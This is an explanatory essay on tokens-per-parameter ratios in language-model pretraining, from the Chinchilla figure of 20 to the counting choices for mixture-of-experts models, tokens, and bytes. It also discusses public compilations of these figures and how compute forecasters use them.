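# Tokens per parameter in language-model training: compiling the public record and using it in scaling forecasts

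## What tokens per parameter measures and where the figure of 20 came from

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Tokens per parameter is the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters. The AI company DeepMind trained its 2022 model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

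Forecasters of AI progress compile tokens-per-parameter ratios because they show how developers split training compute between a larger model and more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers usually know their total compute in advance, from how many chips they have and how long they can run them. Outsiders can estimate the total in the same way, but to work out the model's size and the amount of training text from it, they have to assume a ratio. Forecasters have usually assumed 20 tokens per parameter, a figure from the same paper, though developers have since moved far from it.

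### Parameters and the cost of training

The ratio describes pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model predicts each next token in a large collection of text. The average error of those predictions is the pretraining loss. The token count normally excludes later stages, which turn the raw model into an assistant or train it to reason.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so there is only one parameter count to divide by. Many of the largest downloadable models now use a different design, the mixture of experts. Such a model has parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B as its example. Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and the router picks two, so about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active for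 any one token. The model needs all 47 billion in memory, but it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 13 billion.

That arithmetic leads to the approximation on which most compute estimates rest. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it for dense models. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost of the forward pass, which adds four more. The total is six operations per active parameter per token:

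C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) applied the formula to OpenAI's GPT-3 in the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*: 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Their table of compute estimates already had a column for the share of parameters active for each token, which was one half for Google's T5 models because they divide their parameters between an encoder and a decoder.

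For a mixture-of-experts model, the compute estimate 6ND should use the active parameter count, because the total count makes it far too high. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that its larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. 6ND comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active count and about 33 times as much with the total count.

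Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, takes compute that grows with the length of text the model handles at once (the context length), and 6ND omits this part even for dense models. Brown and colleagues put attention at typically less than 10% of total compute for the models they analysed. For six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues made a fuller count and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. From the expressions in Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted compute, as a fraction of 6ND, is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it). For GPT-3, with a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that is 1.4%. With ordinary attention and a context of about 147,000 tokens, the same model would need twice the compute that 6ND gives. The error is small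 beside a forecaster's other uncertainties for most pretraining runs, but long-context training should be checked separately.

### How the advice changed between 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, wanted to know how best to use a fixed amount of compute. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens of distinct text and fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from parameters, tokens or compute. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute, and they wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that, under these fits, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Tokens per parameter would therefore fall to about a third with every tenfold increase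 in compute.

They also noticed that their equations contradicted each other at large scale. Data grew so slowly under this advice that the loss predicted from compute eventually fell below the lowest loss the data could support. They placed the contradiction near 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and concluded that their laws had to break down at or before that point. That scale seemed many orders of magnitude away, but about two years later DeepMind was training models with more than half that compute.

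Brown and colleagues followed this advice with GPT-3, citing the scaling laws as their reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Their largest model had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. However, they trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest, with 125 million parameters, had 2,400 tokens per parameter. Each model's ratio resulted from the fixed number of tokens and was not chosen separately. Models older than GPT-3 could also have very high ratios. RoBERTa-Large, a text model, took about as much compute to train as the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it had 355 million parameters and 2 trillion tokens, for a ratio of about 5,600, compared with 113 for the GPT-3 model.

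Other developers kept training on about 300 billion tokens while making their models larger. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, at 1.1 tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then reopened the question with over 400 training runs, using models of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They thought the earlier result came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run so that the model settles by the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and had treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse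 than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. This made training on modest amounts of data look less effective than it is, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Kaplan and colleagues had checked their schedules and found little effect on results at convergence. That check may well have been sound, but the compute-efficient runs they recommended stop well short of convergence. Model size also mattered, because many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters and the trend in the best model size changes slightly at larger scales.

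The DeepMind team used three methods to estimate how parameters and training tokens should grow with compute. First, it took the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a trend through those runs, which gave exponents of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens. Second, it fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes on each budget, and found the size at the bottom of the resulting U-shaped loss curve. This gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. Third, it fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs, which gave 0.46 and 0.54. All three results suggested that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens.

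If parameters and tokens both rise with the square root of compute, their ratio is the same at every scale, so a single figure can describe it. Under the 2020 exponents, the ratio changes with scale.

### Where the figure of 20 comes from

The figure of 20 comes from projections in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They extended the trend through the lowest-loss runs and estimated that a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion needs 205.1 billion, and one with 1 trillion needs 21.2 trillion. The ratio stays between 20 and about 22 across all the model sizes they listed. Forecasters borrowed this compute-optimal ratio, which is the number of tokens per parameter that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

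The paper's own figures vary more than the later rule of thumb suggests. For a 175-billion-parameter model, its table gives 3.7 trillion tokens and its text gives 4.2 trillion, or 24 per parameter. Its fitted loss formula gives 94 tokens per parameter at a trillion parameters, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes that fit. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 on other data.

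Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea with Chinchilla. Their analyses put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion for reasons of data and computing efficiency, and trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. That ratio is therefore partly a result of convenience. By the 6ND formula, a 40-billion-parameter model on the same budget would have been trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter.

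Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test with a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 of the subjects. The result was enough to overturn the practice of the previous two years, but it is much weaker evidence for 20 in particular. The team had only two comparable runs at this scale, so the comparison established only that about 20 tokens per parameter beats about 1. The case for 20 over 10 or 60 rests on extrapolation from much smaller runs, since Chinchilla's compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets.

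### Splitting a compute budget

Given a ratio, the rest is algebra. Write r for tokens per active parameter, so that D = rN. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6rN². Solving for N, and then multiplying by r to get D:

N = √(C / 6r)

D = √(Cr / 6)

Chinchilla provides a check. With C = 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and r = 20, the square root of C / (6r) = 4.8 × 10²¹ is about 70 billion parameters, and the square root of Cr / 6 = 1.9 × 10²⁴ is about 1.4 trillion tokens.

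With the same compute but a ratio of 500, the formulas give about 14 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens. That is a fifth of the parameters and five times the data of the split at 20. The two models would be identical in a forecast of compute alone, but they would differ greatly in how much text the developer had to find and in what each answer would cost to produce. Forecasting either of those requires r as well as C.

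Because of the square roots, an error in r causes a proportionally smaller error in the data estimate. A forecaster who guesses r too low by a factor of 25, as in this example, gets the data wrong by a factor of five, and one who is off by a factor of two gets it wrong by about 40%. If compute grows by a factor g and the ratio by a factor h, tokens grow by √(gh) and parameters by √(g/h). When compute quadruples at a constant ratio, model size and data both double. If the ratio doubles as well, data grows 2.8 times and the model only 1.4 times. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of how r will change, and its 2022 value is a poor guide.

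### Where recent models stand

Few developers now follow the 2020 or 2022 results. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected data on 257 base models whose reports state both parameters and training tokens. Among dense models of 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter, about 50 times the Chinchilla figure. The main reason, given by Erdil (2024) in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, is that once a model has many users, a smaller one trained for longer saves more in running costs than it adds in training costs.

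Larger models show the same trend less evenly. The table draws on the GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers, DeepSeek's report and, for the models of 2024 and 2025, *training tokens per parameter*, a table kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. All the models except GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Developers mostly publish neither the parameter count nor the token count for the leading closed models.

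| Model | Year | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
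| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |

Meta's dense model Llama 3.1-405B is within a factor of two of Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The four mixture-of-experts models are far above 20 when tokens are divided by active parameters. Three of them are close to 20 when tokens are divided by total parameters, but there is little evidence that their developers were following the Chinchilla rule. Hoffmann and colleagues ran their experiments on dense models, in which active and total parameters are the same, so their result doesn't show which count to use for a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also trained V4-Flash on almost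 as much text as V4-Pro, which gave it 113 tokens per total parameter.

The resemblance can cause large errors in a forecast, because the N in C ≈ 6ND is the active parameter count. Using V4-Pro's ratio of 21 tokens per total parameter for r, with its compute of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, gives a model with 280 billion active parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens.

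## Deciding which tokens and which parameters to count

A mixture-of-experts model has at least two parameter counts, active and total. The token count is just as ambiguous, because a developer's headline figure may include repeated text, images or machine-written text, and may exclude the tokens that an earlier version of the model was trained on. Some of these choices change the ratio of tokens to parameters by a few per cent, but the choice between active and total parameters can change it by a factor of thirty.

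### Active or total parameters

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 14.8 trillion training tokens, 37 billion active parameters and 671 billion total parameters, which works out to 400 tokens per active parameter and 22 per total parameter. The counts in *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, work out to 484 tokens per active parameter and 15.5 per total parameter.

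Counting active rather than total parameters can change which of two models has the higher ratio of tokens to parameters. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K2 in July 2025, tokens per active parameter rose by 21%, but tokens per total parameter fell by 30%. Two forecasters could therefore correctly calculate opposite trends from the same two models.

The two ratios differ by a factor equal to total parameters divided by active parameters. This factor is 1 for a dense model, 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and 31 for Kimi K2. In Epoch AI's table of ratios, it is about 4 for xAI's Grok-1 (2023) and Databricks' DBRX (2024), and 7.5 for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large (2024). Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), which makes the factor 27. Because the factor varies so much between models,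 no constant converts a trend in one ratio into a trend in the other.

Active parameters are the right divisor for questions about computation, including training compute and the cost of serving users. Total parameters suit questions about memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte, though each token uses only about 32 gigabytes of it. The total also roughly measures how much information the model can store. The commentator Alan D. Thompson lists both counts in his public table of models for much the same reasons.

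Developers' terms can mislead. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on Kimi K2's successor, gives K2 a "sparsity of 48", which is its 384 experts divided by the 8 that process each token. Dividing the total parameters by 48 would give about 22 billion active parameters instead of 32 billion, because attention layers and some other parts of the model process every token. Sparsity also commonly means the share of parameters that a token does not use, which is 97% for Kimi K2. The same report puts K2's total at 1.04 trillion parameters, which lowers its tokens-per-parameter ratio from 15.5 to 14.9. The difference is small, but the more precise total is the one to record.

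### With or without embeddings

Some parameters are used in almost no arithmetic. A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. Reading a row involves no multiplication, so *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills its database, counts the table's parameters but assigns the table zero operations. The output matrix, which turns the model's final numbers into a score for every vocabulary entry, does require arithmetic, even when it is the same size as the embedding table.

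DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens and a width of 7,168, so its input table has 0.93 billion parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) confirms that the output matrix is separate, which adds another 0.93 billion. If the published 37 billion active parameters include both, leaving out the input table raises tokens per active parameter from 400 to 410, and leaving out the output matrix as well raises it to 421, while tokens per total parameter stay at 22.

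Counting embeddings changes the tokens-per-parameter ratio more in small models. Epoch AI calculates that the two embedding tables in the original 2017 Transformer hold 62 million of its roughly 210 million parameters. Leaving them out would raise that model's ratio by around 40%.

Scaling-law experiments usually involve small models, so whether embeddings are counted can affect the result. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni et al., 2026) cites later work that traces part of the disagreement between Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. to this choice. For large models, someone compiling the record can reasonably keep the published parameter count, embeddings included, and note the vocabulary size and model width so that others can subtract the embeddings.

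### Tokens seen, unique tokens and dataset size

The D in C ≈ 6ND is the number of tokens seen, which counts a passage again each time the model trains on it. A forecast of how much text developers will need should use the number of unique tokens, which counts repeated text only once. The two counts differ when a developer trains for more than one epoch (one full pass) on any part of the data.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives enough detail to calculate both tokens seen and unique tokens per parameter for Meta's LLaMA-65B. The model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Training covered Wikipedia 2.45 times, the books 2.23 times and most of the web text about 1.1 times, but only 64% of the code from GitHub. Wikipedia supplied 4.5% of the tokens seen, or 63 billion, and dividing by 2.45 gives 26 billion unique tokens. Repeating this for each source, and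 counting only the code used in training, gives about 1.23 trillion unique tokens. With 65.2 billion parameters, LLaMA-65B has 21.5 tokens seen per parameter and 18.8 unique tokens per parameter.

Epoch AI gives a different figure for LLaMA-65B, 1.34 trillion tokens in one epoch, which appears to come from a mix-up of units. In its note, Epoch multiplies each source's size on disk by the number of passes, for a total of 5.24 terabytes, and converts this to 1.05 trillion tokens at a standard 200 million tokens per gigabyte. Dividing the reported 1.4 trillion tokens by 1.05 trillion gives 1.34, but this ratio is a correction to the conversion rate, not a count of tokens. One pass over the whole dataset, including the code the model never reached, would be about 1.26 trillion tokens. Epoch then multiplies 1.34 trillion by an average of 1.09 epochs and lists the model at 22.4 tokens per parameter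 in its table, about 4% too high.

Even 1.23 trillion is probably an overestimate of the distinct text. Two of Meta's sources, which together supplied 82% of the tokens, both come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Meta describes removing duplicates within each source but not between the two, so the same page could appear in both.

Dataset size is a third quantity, and it can be larger than the number of tokens seen. The developers of Skywork-13B, a Chinese-English model, assembled 6 trillion tokens but trained on only 0.53 of an epoch, or 3.18 trillion. The correct ratio is 245 tokens per parameter, but a compiler who used the announced dataset size would get 462. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, Epoch AI could not tell whether the last trillion of its 9 trillion training tokens were new text or part of a second pass. The compute estimate is the same either way, but the unique count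 could be 8 trillion or 9 trillion.

Tokens seen should be the default, partly because unique counts are often missing. Epoch AI's database, which covers many kinds of AI besides language models, lists the number of epochs for only 809 of its 3,731 models. When that number is missing, leaving the unique count blank is safer than assuming a single epoch.

### Later stages and continued pretraining

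Counting the stages after pretraining would barely change DeepSeek-V3's ratio of tokens to parameters. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU hours (one chip working for one hour) on pretraining, 119,000 on context extension (training on longer texts) and 5,000 on post-training (turning the model into an assistant). Pretraining took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, so context extension can have covered at most about 0.66 trillion tokens, and probably fewer, since long texts take more computation per token. Including it would raise tokens per active parameter from 400 to at most 418. The 5,000 hours exclude the training of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

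However, compilers need to apply the same rule to every model. Epoch AI counts 366 billion pretraining tokens and 13 billion fine-tuning tokens for BLOOM-176B, a 2022 open-weight model, but only the pretraining tokens for DeepSeek-V3. BLOOM's ratio is 2.15 with the fine-tuning tokens and 2.08 without them.

Continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished base model on a large new body of data, can double the number of tokens per parameter. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text, images and video. Moonshot then trained the model on another 500 billion tokens at shorter context lengths and 200 billion at longer ones.

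| Tokens counted for Kimi K2.5 | Tokens | Per active parameter | Per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New joint pretraining only | 15 trillion | 469 | 14 |
| Kimi K2's pretraining and the joint pretraining | 30.5 trillion | 953 | 29 |
| Both, with the long-context stage | 31.2 trillion | 975 | 30 |

The 30.5 trillion figure is the one to use for estimating all the pretraining compute behind the model, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. An estimate of the compute Moonshot used between the two releases should use 15 trillion instead. Anyone adding up compute across a company's models also has to use the smaller figure, to avoid counting Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens twice.

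Neither figure shows that Moonshot planned a model with 953 tokens per active parameter. It chose 484 for Kimi K2, then continued training the same network for K2.5. On a chart that lists the two models as separate designs, the ratio would seem to double in about half a year. To track how developers split a training budget, I would keep K2's 484 and mark K2.5 as a continuation.

The chain can also run across companies. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding-tool company Cursor pretrained Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Even without a token count for Cursor's pretraining stage, 30.5 trillion tokens would be a usable lower bound for Composer 2.

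Epoch AI includes the compute of a pretrained base model in the new model's total and records fine-tuning in a separate column. It treats training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or if a separate phase clearly starts from a pretrained model. Kimi K2.5 is hard to classify under this rule because Moonshot describes the 15-trillion-token phase as pretraining, although it started from a finished model. Recording the base model and the tokens of each stage avoids the need to choose between the two labels.

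### Images, synthetic text and reinforcement learning

Once an encoder has turned an image into tokens, the language model processes them like text tokens, so they count toward D in a compute estimate but not in an estimate of demand for text. In Moonshot's smaller comparisons, a mix of 10% visual and 90% text tokens from the start of training did best. If Kimi K2.5 used that mix, about 1.5 trillion of its 15 trillion new tokens were visual, and it trained on 29 trillion text tokens over both rounds of pretraining, or 906 per active parameter.

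The number of tokens in an image or video also depends on the encoder. Kimi K2.5's encoder averages video frames in groups of four, which cuts the number of video tokens to a quarter. Another trillion tokens went into training the vision encoder alone, before joint pretraining. That training updated none of the language model's parameters, so those tokens don't belong in the model's tokens-per-parameter ratio.

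Synthetic text, which another model has written or rewritten, takes as much compute to train on as any other text, so it counts as tokens seen. However, it adds less to the demand for human writing. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SK Telecom, gives a single total of about 8.2 trillion tokens for web text, code, books, synthetic data and other material. That total is enough to estimate training compute, but it gives only an upper limit on the amount of human-written text. 6ND also excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

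Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from scores on them, fits the ratio worst. Producing a token takes about a third as much compute as learning from it, and the model never learns from many of the tokens it produces. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct several copies of a model working in parallel, it updated only the copy in charge and excluded the helpers' output from the learning objective. The helpers' tokens took compute to produce but did not use up any of the available text. It makes more sense to record reinforcement learning as compute, in FLOP or GPU hours, than to add its tokens to D.

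### Bytes per parameter

The amount of text in a token varies with the tokenizer. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (one byte stores an unaccented Latin letter) and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, so the same text contains fewer of them. On plain English text, Limisiewicz and colleagues measured 4.57 bytes per token for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 and 6.16 for SuperBPE, which allows tokens to span several words. A terabyte of such text is about 219 billion tokens with the Llama 3 tokenizer and 162 billion with SuperBPE.

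The team wanted to know whether the compute-optimal ratio stays constant in tokens or in bytes. This is hard to test with an ordinary tokenizer because changing the vocabulary also changes the number of parameters. They therefore used the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads raw bytes and groups them inside the model, starting a new group wherever the next byte is hard to predict. Adjusting the threshold for starting a group changes the average group length but not the parameter count. The team trained 988 of these models, with settings from 1 to 12 bytes per group, and 320 more with conventional tokenizers. The models had 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters, with compute budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. To compare them fairly, the team measured loss per byte of text instead of per token.

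For each budget and each number of bytes per token, T, they found the amount of data with the lowest loss, B, in bytes. They then fitted

B ∝ C^α T^β

The number of tokens is B/T, so C ≈ 6NB/T. Solving for N shows that the best number of bytes per parameter is proportional to C^(2α−1) T^(2β−1). If β were 1, the best number of tokens would not depend on the tokenizer, and the usual practice of counting tokens would be right. If β were 0.5, the best number of bytes per parameter would be the same for every tokenizer.

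The fits gave a β of 0.479 for the byte-level models and 0.446 for those with conventional tokenizers, both much closer to 0.5 than to 1. Under the second fit, going from single characters to SuperBPE lowers the optimal number of bytes per parameter by about 18% and the optimal number of tokens per parameter more than sevenfold. For English, the optimum was near 60 bytes per parameter, which is 20 tokens per parameter for a tokenizer with 3 bytes per token and 13 for Llama 3's.

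This is good evidence that bytes are the better unit for comparing English-language models with different tokenizers, but the value of 60 is less certain for large models. The byte-level fit has an α of 0.475, which implies that the optimal number of bytes per parameter falls by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. The fit for conventional tokenizers implies almost no change. DeepSeek-V3 used more than a thousand times the compute of the largest runs in the study, so the decline would compound over at least three tenfold increases. The parameter count in these fits also excludes embeddings.

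Counting bytes has its own problem, because some scripts need more bytes to express the same content. At a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the optimum was 62 bytes per parameter for English, 58 for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian. The team also doubled the length of English text by inserting a meaningless byte between each pair of real ones. The optimum rose from 62 to 91, so neither the number of bytes nor the amount of information fully explains the optimum.

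For published models, the tokenizer has a modest effect compared with the choice between active and total parameters. LLaMA-65B was trained on 5.24 terabytes of text, or 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.7 bytes per token. Llama 3-70B has ten times as many tokens per parameter as LLaMA-65B (214 versus 21.5) and about twelve times as many bytes per parameter (980 versus 80). The 980 figure assumes 4.57 bytes per token, a rate that comes from English text, whereas Llama 3's training data was more varied. Tokens are the practical default because developers publish token counts and the compute estimate 6ND requires them. Open-weight models normally come with their tokenizers, so anyone compiling the record can measure bytes per token on a sample of text and list the result next to the token count.

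### A record template

It is better to store the separate counts and calculate the ratios from them, because a compiler who stores only a ratio cannot change its definition later. Epoch AI's database already has fields for the base model and the number of epochs, along with notes on the evidence behind each figure. The template below adds fields for the other choices and is filled in for two models. A dash means the figure has not yet been established, and a zero means there is nothing to count.

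| Field | Question it serves | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Training compute, serving cost | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Total parameters | Memory, capacity | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Embedding parameters, input and output | Comparison with scaling laws | 1.85 billion | – |
| Tokens seen in the model's own pretraining | Compute of this run | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion |
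| Tokens seen by the base model | Compute of all runs together | 0 | 15.5 trillion (Kimi K2) |
| Long-context tokens | Compute of later stages | under 0.66 trillion (imputed) | 0.7 trillion |
| Unique text tokens | Data supply | – | – |
| Image and video tokens | Data supply | 0 | 1.5 trillion (imputed) |
| Synthetic tokens | Data supply | – | – |
| Bytes per token | Comparison across tokenizers | – | – |
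| Post-training compute | Total compute | 5,000 GPU hours | – |
| Tokens per active parameter | Split of training compute | 400 | 469 alone, 953 with Kimi K2 |
| Tokens per total parameter | Text relative to capacity | 22 | 14 alone, 29 with Kimi K2 |

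## Collecting the figures and estimating the missing ones

Developers publish token counts for most large open-weight models, though the counts are often scattered across sources and loosely worded. They publish almost nothing that would let a reader calculate tokens per parameter for the leading closed models. Anyone compiling the record has to decide which sources to trust first, how to estimate the missing counts, and how to keep those estimates separate from the disclosed figures.

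### Where to look for a token count

Technical reports deserve the most weight because developers often break training down by stage in them. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's report on a reasoning model that Microsoft announced in June 2026, is unusually complete. The abstract rounds the model's size to 35 billion active and 1 trillion total parameters, while a table of configurations gives 34.7 billion and 962 billion. Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, then used another 3.55 trillion for "mid-training", with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Using the table's parameter counts, pretraining alone comes to 865 tokens per active parameter and 31 per total parameter, or 967 and 35 with mid-training included.

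The report also gives details that most developers omit. Microsoft used no synthetic text in pretraining. The model's input and output embeddings share one table of 200,019 entries by 6,656 values, or 1.33 billion parameters. Microsoft also states the ratio it aims for in its main runs, 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, whereas for most models outsiders can see only the resulting ratio. Microsoft offered the model only to selected partners at launch, so a developer can evidently publish its counts without publishing its weights.

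Model cards, the short documents that accompany a release, come next. They tend to give one rounded total. Meta's card for Llama 3.3, for example, lists "~15 trillion tokens" with no breakdown by stage. That is enough to calculate a ratio of 214 tokens per parameter, but not to tell whether the total includes a long-context stage.

Some counts exist only in a developer's blog post or in a reply to a user. For Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, Epoch AI took its figure of 3 trillion tokens from a response on GitHub. Such a reply takes precedence over any outsider's guess because it comes from the developer. But it rarely specifies what the count includes, and its author can edit or delete it later, so the record should include the exact wording, the date, the link and a saved copy.

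Press reports come last, partly because journalists round numbers. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral trained its newest large model on 4,000 Nvidia chips, but Mistral's announcement gives the number as 3,800. Misreadings can cause larger errors. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison at first mistook MAI-Thinking-1's 35 billion active parameters for its total size, then corrected his post after reading the technical report. A compiler who copied the figure from the first version would have calculated about 860 tokens per total parameter instead of 31.

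However, press reports are sometimes the only source, especially for hardware. Franzen's article gives the training time of Mistral's model as roughly two months. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) includes OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training.

### Three public compilations

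Three public compilations save much of this searching. Epoch AI's table of ratios has 37 models, from Chinchilla in March 2022 to LG's EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, and all except Chinchilla are open-weight. Eric Tramel keeps a tracker of 39 open-weight models released since January 2024. Thompson (2023) maintains a page on data ratios on his site LifeArchitect, with a chart of selected models from his larger *Models Table*.

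| | Epoch AI | Tramel | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 37 models, nearly all open-weight | 39 open-weight models | Selected dense models |
| Divisor | Active and total parameters, separately | Total parameters | Parameters (active and total are equal) |
| Training compute | Yes, for most models | No | No |
| Evidence beside each count | Notes, calculations and source links | The developer's own wording | Commentary on record ratios |
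| Undisclosed counts | Blank, or an estimate | "Undisclosed" | – |
| Synthetic tokens | No | Yes, for a few models | No |
| Most recent date | Latest model July 2025 | Updated 13 February 2026 | Page updated 26 June 2026 |

Epoch AI's table is the best starting point for work on compute, because it is the only one of the three with a compute estimate and both divisors. Its notes also show how Epoch's staff arrived at their numbers. For Meta's translation model NLLB, they multiplied 18 billion sentence pairs by 20 words per sentence. For Qwen-72B, they wrote "Assuming not trained for multiple epochs." A reader who disagrees with either assumption can change it and recalculate.

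Tramel's tracker is more useful for judging what a developer disclosed, because it quotes the sentence behind each count. The tracker lists Falcon 3 10B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, at 16 trillion tokens, or 1,600 per parameter. According to the quotation, the institute trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, enlarged it to 10 billion parameters, and trained it on 2 trillion more. Because most of the training took place at the smaller size, applying 6ND to each stage gives about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 9.6 × 10²³ if all 16 trillion tokens are counted at 10 billion parameters.

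The quotations also show when a developer has given one total for a whole family of models. Alibaba says its Qwen2.5 models were trained on "up to 18 trillion tokens", so some sizes may have been trained on fewer. Google gives separate counts for Gemma 2: 13 trillion tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model, 8 trillion for the 9-billion one and 2 trillion for the 2-billion one. If Google had published only the largest figure, a compiler might have calculated 6,500 tokens per parameter for the smallest model instead of 1,000.

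Tramel has also started recording the number of synthetic tokens, which the other two compilations lack. So far the tracker has this figure for only six of the 39 models, including 5.5 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4 and zero for Llama 3.1-405B. Another 28 are still marked "TBD".

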